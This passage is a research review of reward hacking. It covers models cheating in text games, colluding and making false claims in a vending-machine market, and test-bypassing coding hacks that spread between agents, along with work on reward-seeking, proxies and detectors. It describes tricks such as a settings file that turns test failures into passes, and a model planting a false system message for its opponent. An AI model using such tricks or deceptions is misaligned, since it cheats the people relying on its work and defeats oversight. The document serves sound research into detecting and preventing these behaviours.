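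It is harder to tell where a strategy comes from when the player is a language model. OpenAI Five started with random play, so it learned its habits from the rewards in its own game. A language model may cheat at a word game the first time it plays, before it has received any reward for playing. That behaviour must come from earlier training, which usually combines imitation of human text with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Dharna and colleagues argue that such broad training has not stopped models from exploiting rewards and can make the problem worse.

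In an early test, described in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (February 2025), Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues at Palisade Research gave language models access to the full code of a chess game and used another language model to check the records for cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues object that the single game used in such studies may not be representative, and that the judgments may be wrong, because a language model can misread a record and people are too slow to read thousands of them.

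### Exploits planted in text games

Roth and colleagues took 21 text games from TextArena, an open-source collection, and added a simulated file system that the player can search. They planted the exploits themselves and know where each one is, so software can detect when a player uses one.

| Planted exploit | Number of players | What counts as a hack | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file with the solution | One | Opening the file | 12.7% |
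| A bug in the game's code | One | Using the bug | 34.8% |
| A file with both players' private instructions | Two | Opening the file | 17.5% |
| A file whose text the game shows to the opponent | Two | Writing to the file | 3.8% |

Each run consisted of three games in a row. The rates are the share of runs in which a model used the exploit at least once, averaged across 12 models.

The bugs differ from game to game. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the faulty code accepts shorter guesses and fills in the missing letters from the answer. If the answer is PLUMB, a guess of S becomes SLUMB, which reveals four letters. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, the rules forbid putting a larger disk on a smaller one, but the code allows it. Solving the puzzle legally with seven disks takes at least 127 moves. A player who uses the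 bug needs only 13: six to move the smaller disks to the spare peg, one to move the largest disk, and six to put the others back on it.

All four are environment exploits, but the experiment did not involve training the models on these games. The models read in their instructions that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, but no actual reward changed their policies. The hack rates therefore measure tendencies the models already had before the experiment.

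OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the lowest average rate across the four exploits, 8.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, 28.5%. A model that avoided one exploit often used another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but used bugs in 28% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to the file that reaches the opponent in 31% of runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Each model had only five runs per game, so in the five games with bugs, a single run changes a model's rate by four percentage points.

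### What makes cheating more or less likely

Roth and colleagues tested five of the models in more detail: Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For most models and games, harder versions led to more hacking. The harder Wordle games allowed as few as two guesses instead of six, the harder Tower of Hanoi puzzles had up to seven disks instead of three, and the harder sliding-tile puzzles started with the tiles more thoroughly shuffled.

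A model has more to gain from cheating when a game is hard. If it wins 90% of honest Wordle games with six guesses and 10% with two, knowing the answer raises its chance of winning by 10 points with six guesses and by 90 with two. File operations don't count as turns, so looking for the answer is no harder with two guesses than with six. Harder puzzles also last longer, which gives a model more chances to stumble on an exploit, but this can't explain the result in Wordle, where the hard version is shorter.

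Instructions to play fair reduced hacking but did not end it. All five models hacked less when told to follow the rules, and less still when told not to use hacks or unintended behaviour. Some prompts added pressure by threatening to replace a model that lost. Pressure had little effect, although Claude and Gemini hacked less when it was higher. These prompts also threatened punishment for mistakes, which may have made the models more careful.

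In another experiment, the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Qwen and Kimi never hacked in this setting. The other three often needed several games to find the solution file, but a model that had opened it once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues therefore call hacking "addictive", though a simpler explanation is that the model now knew where to look. In a separate test, models hacked less when the file was harder to find. Qwen and Kimi always opened it when the prompt gave its location but never when they had to search for it. The habit lasted because the model remembered earlier games, so clearing that memory would probably end it.

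In two-player games, each model played against a copy of itself. The prompt described the opponent as a very weak, very capable or cutting-edge language model. For most models, the choice of description changed the hack rate by less than one standard error, although the models differed a good deal from one another. The test could have missed a modest effect because it had only 5 to 15 runs for each combination of model, game and description.

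### Whether the models knew they were cheating

Opening a file is not clearly cheating when the instructions invite a model to use the file system and don't say which files are off limits. Roth and colleagues left this ambiguous on purpose, because instructions for real tasks seldom list everything that is forbidden. In the two-player games, the instructions also mention that the file system contains summaries of past matches, so a model has a legitimate reason to look around there. Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

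In some runs, however, the model's written reasoning suggests that the cheating was probably deliberate. In a Wordle game with two guesses, one model read the code, called the bug a "cheat mechanism" and decided to exploit it. In a game about splitting two dollars, Gemini read in its opponent's private instructions that the opponent needed only 50 cents, and offered exactly that. In another run, it set out to plant a false system message telling the opponent to accept any offer. In one Wordle run, Gemini rejected the bug because using it would break the rules, but kept looking for where the game stored the answer.

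The experiment with different prompts helps distinguish misunderstanding from deliberate cheating. A model that stops hacking when the prompt forbids it may not have known what was allowed, but this doesn't explain hacking that continues despite a ban. The Tower of Hanoi bug is also a clearer case of cheating than the files, because the puzzle's rules forbid the move.

Dharna and colleagues mostly leave staged tests, such as those with planted exploits, out of their collection of anecdotes. The hack rates measure how often models use an exploit that is close at hand. They don't measure how often ordinary games contain one.

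### Training language models through self-play

A language model can also learn new habits from a game's reward. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models through self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides and earned 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The aim was to improve the models' general reasoning. On eight reasoning tests, the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

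Without a correction to the training method, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 to 200 training steps, until the model gave little more than a move such as "bet". Its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to noise in the training signal. The reward depended only on the result of the game, so it did not penalize the model for dropping its reasoning.

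Some of the noise comes from games that favour one side. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games and loses 30%. Its average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. Training then reinforces most of what the first player writes and discourages most of what the second player writes, regardless of quality. These errors cancel over many games, but not within the small batch used for one update.

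Liu and colleagues address this by subtracting the average reward for each role in each game, a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. In the example, the first player gets 0.6 for a win and −1.4 for a loss, while the second gets 1.4 for a win and −0.6 for a loss. With this change, the model kept writing out its reasoning, and its performance on reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%.

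Thinking collapse was therefore probably not reward hacking. Subtracting an average makes training less noisy without changing which policy earns the most reward. If short answers had earned more, the model should still have learned to give them.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0% early in training to 62.5% near the end, but it improved less on reasoning tests than the self-play model did. They concluded that it had learned to exploit this particular opponent. The win rate alone is weak evidence for that, but the smaller gain on the tests is stronger evidence, because general improvement should have raised both.

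In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 more games for self-play. Faulty code could reward the wrong player or reveal hidden cards, so they wrote the code for rewards and hidden information themselves. The language model supplied only the rules, such as which moves are legal and who has won. A second model from a different family then programmed the same game from its description. If the two versions disagreed about the result of any test game, the team rejected the game. This check catches a mistake in one version, but not a flaw in the description or a mistake that both models make.

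The larger collection also needed a different correction for noise, because each variant of a game comes up too rarely to give a reliable running average. GameSmith instead subtracts

b = (Kȳ + κm)/(K + κ),

where ȳ is the average reward in the K other games of the same kind in the current batch, m is a forecast based on earlier batches, and κ (kappa) sets how much weight the forecast gets. With K and κ both at 4, an average of 0.5 and a forecast of 0.1 give 0.3.

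Most of GameSmith's improvement came from imitation. Copying a larger model's games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports that self-play made one competition entrant worse at a game in which players with hidden roles talk and vote. During training, the agent began to choose invalid targets. A language model also leaked information about the roles, which created false training signals. The team abandoned reinforcement learning and entered an agent trained only to imitate 300 artificial examples.

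A related failure occurs outside games, when one model learns to set questions and another learns to answer them. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that this training can collapse after early gains. The questions in each batch look varied, but the model setting them returns to earlier types or tests the same skill in new wording. The return to earlier types resembles the cycles that AlphaStar's league was meant to prevent. *R-Diverse* proposes a separate fix for each problem.

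### Price agreements and false claims in a simulated market

Language models also compete in business simulations. In Vending-Bench Arena, which the company Andon Labs maintains, typically four models run vending machines at the same location. Each starts with $500, sets its own prices and tries to make as much profit as possible in a simulated year. The models can email and negotiate with one another, and their instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception or price-fixing.

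Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate prices or sales. Every run had at least one such email. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims and about 21% involved collusion. In one case of collusion, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water.

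A language model sorted the emails, and software checked their factual claims against the simulation's records. Repeating the process with two other language models as judges gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%.

The evidence that the false claims were lies is weak. Reasoning was available for 218 of the misaligned emails. It confirmed intent in 33 of them, mostly intent to collude, but in none of the 131 emails with false claims. The researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some intent. However, the summaries did show knowing misrepresentation in 69 emails that had passed the other checks.

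Many false claims may have been careless mistakes. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73% of these cases they had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. But confusion does not fully explain the misaligned emails, because agents kept 57% of the promises to transfer money or goods in those emails, compared with 32% in neutral ones.

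An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. If the chance is normally 12.6%, this raises it to about 19%. Misaligned emails became rarer over the year, which is evidence against the idea that the agents gradually learned that deception is useful. More capable models did not send them more often.

Price-fixing serves the agents' assigned goal of profit, and the software allows it. It breaks the intended rules only if the designers meant competition law to apply in the simulation. The simulation did not train the models, so they did not learn price-fixing from its reward.

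In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), pricing agents built on different language models also kept prices high without talking to each other, although differences in how agents make decisions might make collusion harder. Of the three models that colluded, the one that held the highest price earned the least. Its partners charged a few cents less, and it responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Keppo and colleagues that found less collusion when the models differed, so the effect of mixing models remains uncertain.

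*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a conversation in which three simulated sellers openly agree on a price of 15 and keep to it through the tenth and final round. A seller who knows it is the last round can usually gain by undercutting the others, because they can't retaliate. If these sellers knew the game was ending, they may have been following the friendly tone of the conversation more than maximising profit.

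### Reward hacks that spread between coding agents

Outside games, language models can learn exploits from one another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied programs that pass their tests without solving the task in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Such a program may stop the tests early and report success, return an object that counts as equal to any correct answer, or add a settings file that turns failures into passes.

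The team first trained small open models on documents about the testing software, then rewarded them for passing tests that could be fooled. As sources of the hacks, they chose two of the resulting models, which had learned through reinforcement to hack using their earlier knowledge. Models trained only on the documents or only with reinforcement learning passed on almost no hacks.

Other agents without such training then saw several of a source's programs for different tasks before writing their own. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if software found one of the three tricks in its code, it passed the weak tests, and it failed a stricter test that the tricks couldn't bypass. The table shows the results for one source, which mostly used the settings file.

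| Model that saw the examples | Hacks after 3 examples | Hacks after 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A low hacking rate may mean that a model rejects the hack or that it can't carry it out. The rate may also depend on the situation. When GPT-5.5 could revise programs that had failed the tests, it used a hack in 14.5% of those cases after three examples and 24.9% after ten.

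Hacks also spread through shared memory and written plans. When an agent that had learned to hack wrote plans for other agents, up to 41% of tasks led to a hack, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with at most 1% when the planner hadn't learned to hack.

Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare hack will spread along a chain of agents, each of which sees k passing programs from the one before. Let θ (theta) be the chance that an agent produces a hack when exactly one of those programs contains one, and u its chance of writing a passing program when none does. The share of hacks is then multiplied at each step by about

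R = kθ/u.

With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, R is 1.25 and hacks become more common. If the agent writes passing programs twice as often, R falls to 0.625 and hacks die out because honest solutions displace them. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, one hack did become more common, and the code comments defending it became more frequent and more persuasive.

Hu and colleagues tested prohibitions while training single agents, but did not test whether they stop hacks from spreading between agents. Prompts that described the tricks and forbade them delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' reasoning often hid the hacks or presented them as legitimate. One model still recognised the tricks as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

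Code review reduced the spread of hacks. When agents had to check their own programs, every model tested produced fewer hacks, though most still produced some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that a program had passed the weak tests.

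## Predicting unintended strategies and testing for them

The reviewing agents in the coding experiments caught hacks only after another agent had written them. Developers would rather know before training whether a reward or simulator contains an exploit, which exploit their agents will find, and when. Whether an exploit exists is largely a mathematical question, but learning which one agents will find, and how soon, mostly requires experiments.

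### Why almost every proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Joar Skalse and three colleagues, compares two reward functions. The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy is the reward they use in training. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ with

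J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the total reward that a policy earns on average.

In the invented flag game from the first section, suppose the designers want wins but reward the agent each time it picks up the enemy flag. Suppose also that the agent has three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Pickups per game (proxy) | Games won (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 | 90% |
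| Defend | 2 | 60% |
| Stand still | 0 | 0% |

Both rewards rank the three policies in the same order, so with only these three the pair is unhackable. But an agent can also choose among them at random. If it attacks in half its games and stands still in the other half, it averages 5 pickups and wins 45% of games. Switching from defending, which averages 2 pickups and wins 60% of games, to this mixture therefore raises pickups but lowers the win rate.

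No mixture would cause trouble if pickups were exactly proportional to wins. Defending wins two-thirds as often as attacking, so it would have to earn two-thirds as many pickups, about 6.7. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Potential-based shaping is safe in this sense when it adds the same amount to every policy's total. OpenAI Five's reward function isn't safe in this sense because a team can gather gold and still lose.

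Safe simplifications of a reward exist when the list of possible policies is finite. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot decides which of three equally important rooms to clean. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic then earns more reward than cleaning both of the other rooms. The neural networks in game-playing agents usually output probabilities, which allow infinitely many policies, so this exception seldom helps them.

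The proof also assumes an environment with fixed rules, so in self-play it applies to an agent only while its opponents stay the same. When the opponents change, the win rates in the table change too, and a proxy that ranked policies correctly before may no longer do so.

A hackable proxy can still be usable. In the flag game, training would probably move a defending agent towards attacking, which increases both pickups and the win rate. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward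 than the reference policy does. If the reference policy is to defend, the proxy in the flag game is not hackable under this definition, since maximising pickups leads to attacking and a 90% win rate. The score in CoastRunners would probably be hackable with ordinary human play as the reference, because the boat earned more points by circling than it could by finishing.

So the strict definition rules out nearly every proxy, including many that would do no harm. The looser definition is closer to what developers care about, but to apply it they need to know which policy maximises the proxy, which is what they were hoping to predict.

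### Which exploit comes first

An agent can only learn from what it tries. Suppose honest play earns 1 point, and two different exploits each earn 2. An untrained agent tries the first exploit by chance in one game out of 100 and the second in one out of 10,000. In a batch of 1,000 games, the first exploit appears about ten times and the second usually doesn't appear at all. Training therefore makes the first more common. Once the agent uses it in every game, the average reward is 2, so the second exploit no longer earns more than average.

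Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in language models, where a model's habits before reinforcement learning affect which behaviours the training strengthens. In games, this suggests watching for what untrained agents do by accident, such as wandering out of bounds in StarCraft.

Exploits that depend on unknown bugs are much harder to foresee. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies. They deliberately replaced the game's score with a reward for staying alive as long as possible and shooting as little as possible. This reward turned out to be fairly harmless, because agents that survived longer also scored more points. But some agents exploited a bug in the simulator that stopped the plane at the start of the level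 while the game kept running, so they survived without flying anywhere.

### When more capable agents start to exploit a flaw

The Riverraid experiment comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxies in four simulations: Riverraid, traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times as big as the smallest. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and with four of those five it fell abruptly.

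In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to let a car merge from a side road onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped the car on the side road. As a hypothetical example, nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten slow to 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine travel at 30 and the average is 27, which earns a higher reward even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

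A developer who tested only the small networks would have had little warning. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most simulations, even where hacking occurred. Longer training had a similar effect to larger networks in a second Riverraid experiment, where the true reward rose and then fell. That experiment rewarded survival but penalised jerky flying too little. Finer control over a car's acceleration also lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, although the proxy hardly changed. Pan and colleagues concluded that extending a visible trend is not enough to predict such changes.

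This early result has limited scope. The researchers deliberately built the flaws into the rewards, and none of the simulations had agents learning to beat one another. For four of the nine proxies, greater capability did no harm. Other evidence is mixed too. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents needed large batches to reach the later stages within the allotted number of games, which supports the idea of thresholds. But in the vending-machine simulation, more capable language models did not send misaligned emails more often.

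### Varied training and reward-seeking

The newest work on how unintended strategies spread in training concerns language models, not agents that learn games through self-play. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework expresses the training pressures behind these changes as quantities, so that researchers can measure and compare them instead of relying on qualitative arguments.

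The earlier post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such trait, reward-seeking, which here means reasoning about what earns reward and acting on it. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Variety in training environments could matter because it reduces the reward available to tricks that work in only one environment, but not to a general habit of looking for what the scoring rewards. Suppose a model trains on 100,000 tasks spread evenly over 10 environments. Each trick can earn reward in 10,000 tasks, while the habit can earn it in all 100,000. With 1,000 environments, each trick can earn reward in only 100 tasks, but the habit can still earn it in all 100,000. The habit can then prevail over the tricks even if the model rarely showed it at first.

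In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. For each tenfold drop in its starting frequency, the variety of training must increase by roughly the same multiple each time for reward-seeking to still dominate. The model is deliberately simplified, so this result is not a measurement.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.

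A model optimizing for its developers' intentions and one optimizing for the grader's approval behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

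| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The shift is large, but this comparison involves only two stages of one run. In a broader test of coding style, the models also deferred more to the grader as training went on, on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed little during training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to any document they read.

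Højmark and colleagues argue that adding more kinds of training task may not remove reward-seeking. Adding race tracks without a lagoon would give the CoastRunners boat less incentive to circle, but a model that correctly works out what each new grader rewards will score well on every task. A Dota 2 or StarCraft agent has little chance to learn such a general strategy, because it has not been trained on text about graders and usually trains on a single reward function.

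### What different tests catch

Because prediction is so limited, developers depend on tests during and after training. The easiest is to plot the reward. A sudden fall shows that something has gone wrong, as when Divine Rapier disrupted OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, and a score above the supposed maximum suggests an exploit. A steady rise is only weak evidence that training is going well, and in StarCraft it misled researchers whose agents were letting the built-in AI fight for them.

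Ratings against past versions show whether an agent has forgotten how to beat old strategies, but they can't reveal a weakness that every version shares. KataGo's misjudgement of rings was probably such a weakness.

People who watch games can catch things that nobody thought to measure, such as a boat on fire in a lagoon. But they see only a sample. If an exploit occurs in 1% of games, someone who watches 20 games has an 18% chance of seeing it, and would need to watch about 300 for a 95% chance. They may also mistake good play for a fault, as OpenAI's team did at first with the baiting. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players learn never to make that kind of move. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, DeepMind's David Silver recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo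 win.

The most direct test for a reward exploit is to measure the true goal separately. Pan and colleagues knew that stopping the merging car was harmful because they also measured journey times. In many games the win rate can be used this way, and it is easy to record even when it is too sparse to train on. A separate measure does not help when an agent achieves the goal by the wrong means, as the StarCraft agents did.

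The most demanding test is to train another agent to attack the first, as researchers did with KataGo. The flaws an attacker can find depend on its own reward. An attacker rewarded only for winning gains nothing by farming an enemy's shields, so it won't discover that the shaped reward allows shield farming. To find such flaws, developers could train an agent on the shaped reward without any bonus for winning and then check how often it wins.

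### Searching for shortcuts before training

The Chinese technology company Xiaomi applies this kind of attack to the training tasks themselves. Its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how it trained two language models on programming, office work, design and computer security. In many of the programming tasks, the model must fix a bug in an old version of a public program, and it earns reward if the fixed program passes a set of tests.

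In early experiments, the models often looked up the published fix. In a task involving pytest, a software testing tool, the model installed a newer release that already had the fix and read the code. Xiaomi responded by cutting the tasks off from the internet and deleting later versions of the programs and any leftover files that might contain the answer.

A "hack agent" then searched each environment for remaining shortcuts. It started from the ones Xiaomi already knew, but also found many that had never appeared in training. Xiaomi closed these and reran the agent, which repeatedly found more, until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

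Xiaomi still expected the models to find shortcuts that the hack agent had missed, so it checked their work during training. For many of the programming tasks, the models made 16 attempts at each problem, and another language model examined the attempts together. If it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer, it set that attempt's reward to zero. An attempt is reinforced according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average, so zeroing one reward also changes what the model learns from the others. Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass honestly, four pass by cheating and eight fail. Without the correction, the average reward is 0.5, and honest and cheating attempts both score 0.5 above it. With the correction, the average falls to 0.25, so honest attempts score 0.75 above it and cheating ones 0.25 below.

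The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so there could have been up to about 500 confirmed hacks per step. The figure also excludes hacks that the checks missed. Because the model loses reward only for cheating that the checker confirms, training could in principle favour cheating that is harder to spot. Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that a detector must withstand this pressure once developers use it in training.

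### How reliable automatic detectors are

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested six detectors on agents in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. One detector raises an alarm when the usual ratio between the proxy reward and the true reward changes. Others flag scores far outside the normal range or unusual sequences of actions.

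Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes by hand. Among these, 78.4% of the episodes the system flagged were real cases of hacking, and the system caught 81.7% of all real cases.

False alarms would be a bigger problem where hacking is rare. Suppose that 20% of the labelled episodes contained hacking. The published figures then imply that the system flags about 5.6% of honest episodes. If only 1% of episodes in a real training run contained hacking, 10,000 episodes would produce about 82 correct alarms and 557 false ones, so only 13% of alarms would be correct.

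The study has other weaknesses. Shihab and colleagues had no expert labels for the remaining 13,091 episodes, so they counted one as hacking if at least three of their six detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and leave those episodes out of the accuracy figures. Several of the detectors also require the true reward, which developers often can't measure. A detector of unusual actions doesn't require it, but might well have flagged AlphaGo's fifth-line move. The team's countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but the researchers expect worse results in practice because normal behaviour changes over time and agents adapt to the detectors.

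Pan and colleagues tried to detect reward hacking without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, usually a smaller network that behaved acceptably. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic problem but 45.2% on the pandemic simulation. Another scored 88.1% on the pandemic simulation but 57.1% on a different traffic problem. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one problem. A developer who doesn't yet know what the exploit looks like can't tell which detector to choose.

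### Whether the exploits run out

Some of this evidence suggests that exploits are ordinary software bugs, which developers find and fix until few are left. OpenAI added a penalty that ended the endless running in hide-and-seek, and the StarCraft team closed the gap in its boundary. Despite their theorem, Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. Repeated repair can also improve rewards. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included some models with no hidden bad behaviour. This reward was more robust, and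 the quality of the investigations rose steadily during training.

The opposing view is that each repair works only until a stronger optimiser defeats it. The abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues observed fit this view, as do the Go defences that newly trained attackers beat. The anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected show that surprising exploits occur in many kinds of AI system, but not how common they are, because the collection leaves out training runs where nothing odd happened.

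Both sides can cite Xiaomi's hack agent, which kept finding new shortcuts after each repair but eventually stopped finding any. Running a much stronger agent on the same repaired environments would separate the two views. If exploits are ordinary bugs, new ones should become rare even as the search uses ten or a hundred times more computing power. If stronger optimisers keep finding more, the count should jump with each increase. This comparison only works if the environments haven't become more complicated in the meantime, because the new exploits might otherwise come from new code.

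Pan and colleagues made the agents stronger without repairing the flaws, while Xiaomi repaired the flaws but does not report searching again with a stronger agent. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go come closest to combining the two steps, although they concerned blind spots rather than flaws in the reward. New attacks kept working, but both sides had to keep training, and nobody has continued long enough to learn which side would run out of money first.
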